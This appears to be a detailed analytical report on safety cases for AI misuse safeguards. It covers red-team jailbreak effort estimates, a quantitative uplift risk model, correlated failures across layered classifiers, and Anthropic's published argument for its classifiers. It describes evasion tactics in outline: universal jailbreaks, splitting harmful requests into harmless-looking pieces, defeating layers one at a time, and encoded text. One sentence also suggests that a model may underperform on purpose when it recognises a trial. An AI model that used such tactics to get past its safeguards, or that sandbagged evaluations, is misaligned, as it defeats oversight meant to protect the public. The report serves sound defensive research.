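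In more recent tests on cyberattacks, the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

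FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who read only the leaderboard might have thought that beating the safeguards would cost an attacker at least $14,000. FAR.AI's result is compatible with the institute's, because FAR.AI used fixed attacks on the released model, while the institute's experts adapted their attacks to versions that OpenAI had yet to fix. An estimate of the effort needed to beat safeguards therefore means little without a description of the attacker. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a developer whose own red team finds none should first ask whether the team was good enough.

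### The assumptions about attackers that a safety case must state

An effort figure from a red team applies to real attackers only if they have no important advantage over the testers. The developer can make this checkable by stating each assumption separately:

| Assumption | What to state | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The ability of the best attacker in the threat model | Test hours and results broken down by testers' skill |
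| Money | What attackers can spend on accounts, computing and paid help | Measured cost of an attack; spending in past cases |
| Time | Hours per attacker, and total hours a month from all attackers | Records of accounts that repeatedly set off the classifier |
| Access | Which products, settings and exemptions attackers can reach | Tests through every route; records of who has exemptions |
| Knowledge | What attackers know about the safeguards | Tests by people who have the full design |
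| Sharing | How fast a working method spreads, and to whom | Monitoring of forums; regular tests with published methods |
| AI help | Which models and how much computing attackers can use to search | Automated attacks with at least the same resources |

Access and knowledge are the easiest to deal with, because the developer can give the testers more than any attacker would have. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for it. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could test others separately. If experts with this access and knowledge need seven hours, an outsider with equal skill will probably need longer. The developer can treat the difference as a margin for error.

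The time attackers spend is hard to measure because the developer sees only the attackers who get caught. Its records will show an account that sets off the classifier fifty times in an evening, but almost nothing of someone who practises on another company's model and arrives with a finished method. Littlewood and colleagues would count that practice as effort, so estimates of total attack hours based on the developer's own records are likely to be too low.

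Money matters partly because it can buy skill. If a threat model describes a novice with $30,000, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer has to explain why the novice wouldn't spend some of it on an expert. The novice doesn't even need an expert if someone has already shared a jailbreak. The building blocks of some jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimates in its announcement that a person could find such material in about fifteen minutes. A safety case should therefore separately estimate the effort to discover a new universal jailbreak and the effort to use a published one, which may be close to zero until the developer blocks the method.

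The assumption about AI help probably goes out of date fastest. In the prototype test, some of Anthropic's testers were already using other language models to develop their attacks. Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in units of an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost more than $1.4 million, which a state could afford but a novice with $30,000 could not. An attacker may need less computing, though, because one success is enough, whereas OpenAI was trying to find as many weaknesses as it could. As automated attacks improve, the same $30,000 will also buy a better search each year. A figure in human hours doesn't measure this, so the developer should also report how much computing an automated attacker needs, and measure it again whenever a much better model becomes available.

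## How does the effort needed to evade a classifier become an estimate of risk?

If an expert needs seven hours to get past a model's classifier, whether the model is safe to release depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how much time the model would save them. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to calculate the risk. They estimate how much a hypothetical company's AI assistant adds to expected annual harm once safeguards are in place.

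The company first decides how much added risk is acceptable. It converts the qualitative risk levels in its safety framework into a threshold, T, measured in expected harm, such as deaths per year. It aims to make the assistant with safeguards about as risky as a less capable model without them.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would send them. The people who build the safeguards don't see this set, because they might tune the safeguards to it. Some requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team. The company can replace these with safer ones if it can show that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

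Each red team member then tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. Testers may reword requests, split them up and take them in any order. They may also use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks from the internet or black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). Testers see their scores and can try again, but only once every five minutes. As in Anthropic's public challenge, this feedback probably makes evasion look easier than it is, which is an error in the safer direction.

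The result is a curve for each tester that plots requests answered against time spent. The curve rises steadily if the tester needs a new trick for every request, but if the tester finds a universal jailbreak, it stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. The company combines these curves and extrapolates them to longer attempts.

Banning testers' accounts would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so in the main test the system only notifies them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. If a tester gets 20 answers in 40 hours and incurs three penalties, and the second team needs 15 hours per new account, the adjusted time for the 20 answers is 85 hours (40 + 3 × 15). The second team can't break the law, so experts adjust the penalty for attackers who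 would, for example by using stolen identities.

Retraining causes a similar problem. The imaginary company retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole request set in an afternoon. So during the test, the company also retrains after every three answers, because experts have judged that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three a day.

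### The uplift model

The next step is to convert the cost of evasion into expected harm, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected attempts per year; an attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | Probability density of an attempt lasting time t | Threat experts |
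| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds if nobody has the assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests per unit of time that a novice makes to the unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |
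| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the assistant and its safeguards | Calculated |

The yearly risk without the assistant, R_none, and with the protected assistant, R_post, are:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and gives the average chance of success over attempts of all lengths. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage. The uplift, U, is the difference:

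U = R_post − R_none

The remaining equation brings in the red team's result:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

With the unprotected assistant, r requests take a novice r/Q units of time. With safeguards, they take E(r) units longer. The novice has the same chance of success, only later. For example, if a novice makes 60 requests a month without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds a day per request, those 60 requests take three months instead of one.

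Because attackers differ, E(r) is a random variable, and the company should use its whole distribution. Even if the average attacker needs a long time to evade the safeguards, a few who do so quickly can account for much of the risk.

The equations can also produce a negative uplift if the safeguards are strong enough, because the calculation has attackers using the assistant even when they would do better without it. A cautious company would set p_none as the minimum value for p_post.

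### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Novices make ten attempts a year, and the safeguards triple the time needed.

| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.014** | **0.155** | **0.050** |

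To get the last column, we divide each length by three and look up the chance of success with the unprotected assistant over that shorter time. Three months with safeguards are equivalent to one month without them, which gives 0.5%. One month is equivalent to ten days (0.1%), and twelve months to four months (2.5%). The model assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so the 0.1% is a cautious figure.

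The unprotected assistant adds 0.155 − 0.014 = 0.141 expected successes a year. With safeguards, it adds 0.050 − 0.014 = 0.036, about a quarter as many. If a success kills 1,000 people on average, the safeguards reduce the uplift from 141 expected deaths a year to 36.

The safeguards work best against short attempts. They cut the chance of success by 80% for one-month attempts but by only 50% for the year-long attempt, which accounts for half of all expected successes once the safeguards are in place.

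The example also assumes that every request takes the same effort to get past the classifier. If an attacker finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it keeps working, the search adds about one working day to a month-long attempt, and the uplift stays close to 0.141. Seven hours is plausible for an expert. According to CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. But if the company blocks each jailbreak within a day, the attacker needs a new one every day. At seven hours each, that roughly doubles the time needed. In this model, blocking jailbreaks quickly can therefore matter as much as making the classifier hard to evade.

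### What happens if the safeguards suddenly fail

After release, many more people will look for jailbreaks, and someone may publish a universal one. The company that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming after release, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month, restricting access if necessary.

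To check whether one month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate attempts that start at random times and safeguards that stop working completely on a chosen date. Attackers keep the progress they made before the failure. In the worked example, someone three months into an attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as after one month with the unprotected assistant. After two more months without safeguards, the chance rises to 2%, the same as after three months with the unprotected assistant. The paper's pseudo-code appears to count the earlier 0.5% twice, which would overstate the risk.

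Because attempts take time, the risk rises gradually. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a response that takes one month is fast enough.

The delay depends heavily on the settings, including the threshold. For the worked example, the same calculation gives the figures below if each attempt succeeds or fails at its end and the chance of success rises linearly between the values above.

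| Time since the safeguards failed | Uplift (expected successes per year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 |
| 10 days | 0.050 |
| 1 month | 0.078 |
| 2 months | 0.100 |
| 3 months | 0.122 |
| 12 months | 0.141 |

The company has almost three months to respond if the threshold is 0.12 but ten days if it is 0.05, which is too short for a response that takes one month.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the company's one month starts only when it identifies the jailbreak. The company therefore has two months to notice it, which could be difficult because a classifier doesn't flag the requests it misses. The company is relying on its red team to find the jailbreak soon after attackers do.

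### The claim tree

Clymer and colleagues organise this into a tree of claims, where X is a class of risks, such as biological weapons, and Y is one pathway to harm within that class.

| Claim | What it states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not increase risk in class X above T | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along pathway Y | Experts' assessment of capability tests |
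| C2 | With safeguards and policies in place, risk through Y stays below T | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The company corrects a dangerous deployment within one month | Company policy |
| C2.2 | Evaluations give an upper bound on risk one month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test does not overestimate the safeguards | C2.2.1.2 to C2.2.1.5 |
| C2.2.1.2 | The request set is representative of real misuse | Expert judgement alone |
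| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | Comparison of the two, and expert judgement that three answers a day are enough |
| C2.2.1.4 | Testers are more competent than novices on average, with similar resources and good incentives | Records of hiring, pay and access |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Arguments that hidden misbehaviour is implausible here |
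| C2.2.2 | The test does not overestimate the cost of bans | Second red team, and expert judgement about illegal methods |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model does not underestimate current risk | Expert judgement alone |
| C2.2.4 | The simulation gives an upper bound if safeguards fail | Expert judgement alone |
| C2.3 | Forecast risk is below T, and a one-month response keeps it there | The definition of the threshold |
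| C3 | The safeguards stay in place | Company policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them |

Three claims rest on expert judgement alone, and C1 nearly does, because experts have to interpret the capability tests. The most important of these is C2.2.3, which covers all the assumptions behind the uplift model and every number that experts supply. E(r) is the only input to the model that comes from people trying to get past the safeguards.

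The support for C2.3 looks like a mistake. The definition of the threshold can't show that the forecast is below it, so the company should cite the model's output instead.

C3 has a more serious gap. Its evidence is about outsiders who might deliberately remove the safeguards, but a setting inside the company caused Anthropic's classifiers not to run on 133 million exchanges. The example describes an input classifier that runs on every request but doesn't present this as a claim that needs evidence.

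C2.2.1.4 is easier to support, since a company can hire skilled people and pay them for results. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors bonuses for raising the estimated risk. They also suggest that contractors hold no shares in the company, since shares would give them a reason to fail. But good incentives don't guarantee a thorough search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly change what it finds.

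### Harms that need few requests or little time

The argument works best when an attacker needs many answers over a long period. In the earlier example, a novice who needs 60 answers spends 60 extra days on evasion. A trained chemist who needs only three would spend three extra days, so the safeguards would hardly slow the project. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

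C1 excludes the chemist by limiting the added risk to novices. That limit is a strong claim to base on experts' reading of capability tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that developers should report uplift separately for different groups. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, and insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring. States are already capable, so they may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

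If a universal jailbreak lets someone cause a disaster within days, the company can't respond in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Their model also gives no weight to attempts shorter than two weeks, which may be reasonable for growing a pathogen but not for writing malicious software. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly breaks risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, worms that damage data could plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra losses each year. A worm can spread within hours, and restricting access to the AI model afterwards wouldn't stop it.

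### Attackers who change their plans

Clymer and colleagues write that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but that all of them "can be made conservative". The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is harder to make conservative than this suggests, because a capable assistant may encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. Suppose it doubles the number of attempts in the worked example from 10 to 20. Expected successes with safeguards rise to 0.100, and the uplift rises from 0.036 to 0.100 − 0.014 = 0.086. Setting a to 20 in both equations gives only 0.072, because this also doubles the risk without the assistant. A conservative model therefore needs separate numbers of attempts with and without the assistant.

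Other researchers' risk models allow for AI changing the number of attempted attacks. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. In his scenario with more capable AI, the number of science and engineering graduates who try each year doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately, so they can distinguish AI that attracts new attackers from AI that makes existing ones more active.

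The assistant may also change the damage per success, although the model uses the same D with and without it. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people in laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths from such attacks from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, the figure could reach 50,000.

The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. They could instead split a project into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes this tactic as hard to detect. Clymer and colleagues' testers may also split requests up, which reduces the problem. The measured effort accounts for the tactic if the testers try it and are good at it.

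The limit of three useful answers a day is more doubtful. It may be realistic for a novice doing laboratory work between questions, but someone using an AI agent to write software could benefit from hundreds a day. In that case, a test that retrains the safeguards after every three answers would make them look stronger than they are.

### How much to trust the number

Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and Righetti's later estimates support that description. He puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15% without the more capable AI and 1.0% with it. His 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%, a factor of more than 80. The safeguards in the worked example reduced uplift by a factor of four, so uncertainty about attackers could easily be larger than any effect the red team measures.

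The curve for the unprotected assistant, p_pre, is also hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI now helps people a lot in obtaining biological information, but describes the effect on the full chain from idea to attack as "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic". "Non-monotonic" means that a newer model doesn't always help more in trials than an older one. One possible reason is that a model recognises the trial and underperforms.

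Researchers could try to measure the effect of safeguards directly. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested whether extra safeguards added anything to those the model's provider already applied. In the two most promising set-ups, the extra safeguards changed the main measure by −4.3 and 0.0 points, and the results did not support a claim of reduced biological risk.

One way to deal with the uncertainty is to choose pessimistic values for every input. Clymer and colleagues warn that taking this too far risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Each pessimistic value also has to raise the estimate of how much risk the assistant adds. A high estimate of what novices can do without AI lowers it, even though it looks cautious.

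The model is more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards, because the numbers for attempts and damage multiply every result equally and so cancel out. In the worked example, the safeguards remove about three-quarters of the uplift whether novices make ten attempts a year or a thousand. A company can therefore use the model to decide whether faster repairs or a stronger classifier would help more, without knowing how many attackers there are. It still needs the numbers for attempts and damage to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

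Other researchers have cited the example widely, including in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but citations don't show that the numbers work in practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing examples, including those on misuse safeguards, are isolated and lack a reusable structure.

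Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases in general rely too much on tests around the time of release and too little on decisions made while the developer is designing and training the system. The objection partly applies to Clymer and colleagues' example, which continues after release but starts with a dangerous model that the company has already trained. The equations in that example can still account for earlier decisions. If a company removes dangerous knowledge during training, p_pre falls, and attackers gain less even from a universal jailbreak. Better defences in society can reduce the damage per attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. Unlike a longer evasion time, these benefits remain when the classifier fails.

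## Do several layers of safeguards multiply into strong protection?

The failure rates of several safeguards can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, which means that a request that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests, only 0.01% get past both. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases, as Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. But if all ten always fail on the same requests, the combined failure rate is still 10%.

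Engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth, and Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. A safety case also needs an estimate of how often the layers fail together, and developers rarely have one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

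### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of the underlying assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

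Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

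Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. One of the Virginia programs failed 71 tests, and two of the California programs also failed all of them.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

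Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and that using several versions might still be worthwhile. But AI models seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Nogueira et al., 2026) compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems and found that different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half of the expected improvement.

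### Why some requests get past every layer

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. We can think of θ(x) as the input's difficulty. Two programmers picked at random will both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

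P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that two separately written programs both fail on an input is the product of their average failure rates plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than the product alone would indicate.

Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to catch, and two safeguards each miss 10% of those and none of the rest. Each misses 1% of harmful requests overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives 0.01%. But 1% of the hard requests (10% of 10%) get past both, which is 0.1% of all harmful requests. The formula also gives 0.1%, with 0.01% from the square of the mean and 0.09% from the variance.

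That is the result for random requests. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that the basic insights from this kind of modelling also apply to security, but there the attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets through 1% of the time, a hundred times the naive figure. It gets worse if the same misses are concentrated in fewer requests:

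| How each layer's misses are spread | Each layer misses | Both miss, random requests | Both miss, hard requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all requests | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% of a hard tenth | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% of a hard fiftieth | 1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| All of a hard hundredth | 1% | 1% | 100% |

A developer who tests each layer alone gets the same 1% in every row. In the last row, more layers with the same blind spot would not add protection.

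Even a weak correlation can do a lot of damage when miss rates are low. If two layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of requests, and their misses have correlation ρ, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to safeguards around language models. In the second row of the table, ρ is only about 0.09, but it makes joint misses ten times as common.

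Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats the layers as random picks from one population. If two layers work in different ways, each has its own pattern of which requests are hard, and the covariance of the two patterns replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be zero, or negative if the requests that are hard for one layer are easy for the other. This is the main argument for using different kinds of layer, but the developer has to show that the covariance is low.

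### What the layers around a model have in common

Companies combine several kinds of safeguard, and some of them overlap a lot. The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between companies.

| Layer | What it depends on | What it may share with other layers | A failure of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The main model's training | Written rules; examples of known jailbreaks | The model follows a harmful request it recognises |
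| Checks on internal activations | The main model's internal activity | The main model; the classifiers' training data and rules | Harmful requests produce unfamiliar internal activity |
| Input and output classifiers | The text of the exchange | Training data, rules and related base models | The classifier can't read a code that the main model can |
| Later review | Stored conversations | Rules and reviewing models; the logging system | Nobody looks until the harm is done |
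| Account bans | Flags from other layers | Every miss by those layers | The attacker opens another account |
| Identity checks | Documents and payment details | Little, if they happen at sign-up | A stolen identity or a trusted insider |

Written rules are the most obvious common cause of failure. A classifier, an activation check and a later reviewer that all rely on the same list of forbidden subjects may all miss a toxin that the list omits. Software settings are another. The flag that kept Anthropic's classifiers off its contractors' traffic also switched off logging, which disabled the later review that might have caught what the classifiers missed.

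An account ban is barely a separate layer of detection, because the company can ban only people it has noticed. Identity checks seem much more independent, since wording that fools a classifier doesn't help anyone forge a passport, but their independence depends on when the check happens. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using classifiers to identify risky answers and giving specialised knowledge only to verified users. If a classifier misses a risky answer, the user never reaches the identity check.

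Developers also can't multiply miss rates when a later layer sees only what an earlier one passes on. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage (a probe that reads the model's internal activity) passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the second classifier never sees a harmful exchange that the probe misses. The miss rates in such an arrangement roughly add up, so two stages that each miss 1% would together miss about 2%.

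### Do different kinds of layer fail differently?

The probe and the external classifier seem to complement each other on the exchanges that both score, even though the researchers trained the probe on the same kind of data, with labels from another of their classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one external classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging two external classifiers' scores, at the same false alarm rate.

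Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the red-teamers' exchanges were fixed in advance. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair using the same data they used to compare the pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a simpler probe on a small open model. It blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of 100 prompts optimised by a search program. On a second model it blocked 49% of optimised prompts, so how well a probe works may depend heavily on the model.

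Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared AI judges with a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules. Their task was to stop harmful actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. The tests included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked:

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
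| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing safeguards that work differently, the rules and a judge, helped much more, although Yang stresses that the data don't establish that even these two fail independently. No attacker was adapting to the safeguards, and one who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. A different mechanism also isn't enough by itself, since the rules missed 53% of a set of unfamiliar actions.

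### What evidence of diversity could a safety case offer?

Showing that one layer misses fewer than 1% of requests from a given source takes about 300 trials with no misses. A developer who tests two layers this way and multiplies the limits gets 0.01% from 600 trials. Showing 0.01% directly takes 30,000 trials of the two layers together with no misses. Multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently, and this assumption replaces about 98% of the testing. Checking it properly would take roughly as much testing as it saves. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at very high levels of reliability.

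A developer can still find out which layers are worth having by running every layer on the same requests, recording each verdict separately and counting the misses they share. The layers' individual scores may not show this. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own misses fell by a fifth, but groups of three AI judges had already stopped everything the new rules caught. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of other techniques.

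These counts go out of date as the developer improves the layers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if a developer retrains every layer on the same red team's findings. Each layer would get better, but more of the remaining failures would be ones the red team never found, and these may be common to all the layers.

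Testing on shared requests also leaves out attackers who work on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately, then all six together, on the same small open model. Their targets were 100 harmful requests:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single layer of the six | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate attacks | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

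The prediction counts the requests for which every separate attack succeeded, so it already allows for some requests being harder than others, but it was still too optimistic. A seventh layer, a separate AI model that classified requests and answers, cut the attack success rate to 3% by itself. Adding the other six lowered it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 26% with that one layer to 83% with all seven, including 23 prompts out of 100 that no single layer refused. Most of these layers were weak, so the results are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. But they are a good reason to attack the assembled system and to report its false alarms as well.

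The red team should also try to defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose an attack needs one trick for each of two layers, and one in a hundred tricks works against each. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt needs about 10,000 attempts to find both tricks at once. If the layers' refusals look different, the attacker can defeat one layer and then the other in about 200 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who broke a series of safeguards stage by stage. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer responds.

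### Layers that add cost and chances of detection

Defenders of layering can accept this and reply that layers don't have to be independent to be useful. A second layer helps whenever it blocks something the first lets through. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Hatton also found that separately written programs don't fail independently, but later showed that combining them can still make a system usefully more reliable.

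This reply is strongest when the layers present different kinds of obstacles. Someone with a working jailbreak may still need a payment method, a false identity and a new account after each ban. Clymer and colleagues add a time penalty for banned accounts, which captures part of this extra effort. The penalty doesn't require the layers to be independent, because it adds hours instead of multiplying probabilities. But it gives a smaller estimate of protection than multiplication would, and another attacker who buys both the jailbreak and the accounts may need far fewer hours.

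Later review can add a lot of protection against long projects. If each harmful exchange has an independent 5% chance of being caught, someone who needs 60 answers has a 95% chance of being caught at least once. But suppose half of all attackers use a code that the reviewers can't read, and the others face a 10% chance per exchange. The average is still 5%, but only about half of the attackers get caught. The developer therefore needs to know how detection varies between methods of attack, and should test the reviewers on conversations that have already got past the classifier.

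## How does a published argument for classifiers work, and where is it weak?

Anthropic has made probably the most explicit public argument that classifiers can keep a capable model safe enough to release. The argument covers known chemical and biological weapons, not newly designed ones. Anthropic first made it in a safeguards report in May 2025, then again in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. The later versions include some of the results that the first one predicted.

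### The forecast of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. Its policy therefore required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. It rejects stricter readings that would require the company to guard against every path or block the likely ones completely.

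A developer can meet this standard without a complete list of failure modes. The cost is that the top claim is about obstacles, and doesn't say how much risk remains. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A non-expert needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.
2. To get them, the non-expert needs a jailbreak that works across the whole domain and leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak".
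3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find.
4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will probably notice and fix it quickly.
5. So effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

Anthropic wrote that it couldn't make confident numerical statements about the risk of a catastrophe, so this forecast is the closest thing to a bound in the argument. The forecast is useful because it covers jailbreaks that nobody had found yet and because later experience can prove it wrong.

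The evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find came mainly from the public challenge of February 2025. The four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average excludes the time spent by people who failed. All participants together spent roughly 3,700 hours, or about 925 hours per success.

Neither figure describes the classifiers that Anthropic deployed in May. Those were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic warned that this might make them less robust. It replayed successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty against both the deployed system and a prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. The deployed system blocked 98.3% of them and the prototype blocked 93.1%. The deployed system also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, but these were all variations on 25 questions,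 so they amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. The attacks in both tests were fixed in advance.

Anthropic tested quick repair on about 16,000 red-team prompts. It split them by date, had language models write variations on the earlier jailbreaks, and trained a classifier on the result. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deployment could add days. The later prompts came from the same red-teaming programme, and its members probably reused many of their methods, so the experiment is better evidence about repeated methods of attack than about new ones. False alarms on one set of advanced biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

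The forecast depends on how often somebody publishes a jailbreak and how long Anthropic takes to fix it. If jailbreaks appear at regular intervals, the share of days on which one works is simple to calculate:

| A new public jailbreak appears every | Fixed in 3 days | Fixed in 10 days | Fixed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 90 days | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 180 days | 2% | 6% | 17% |

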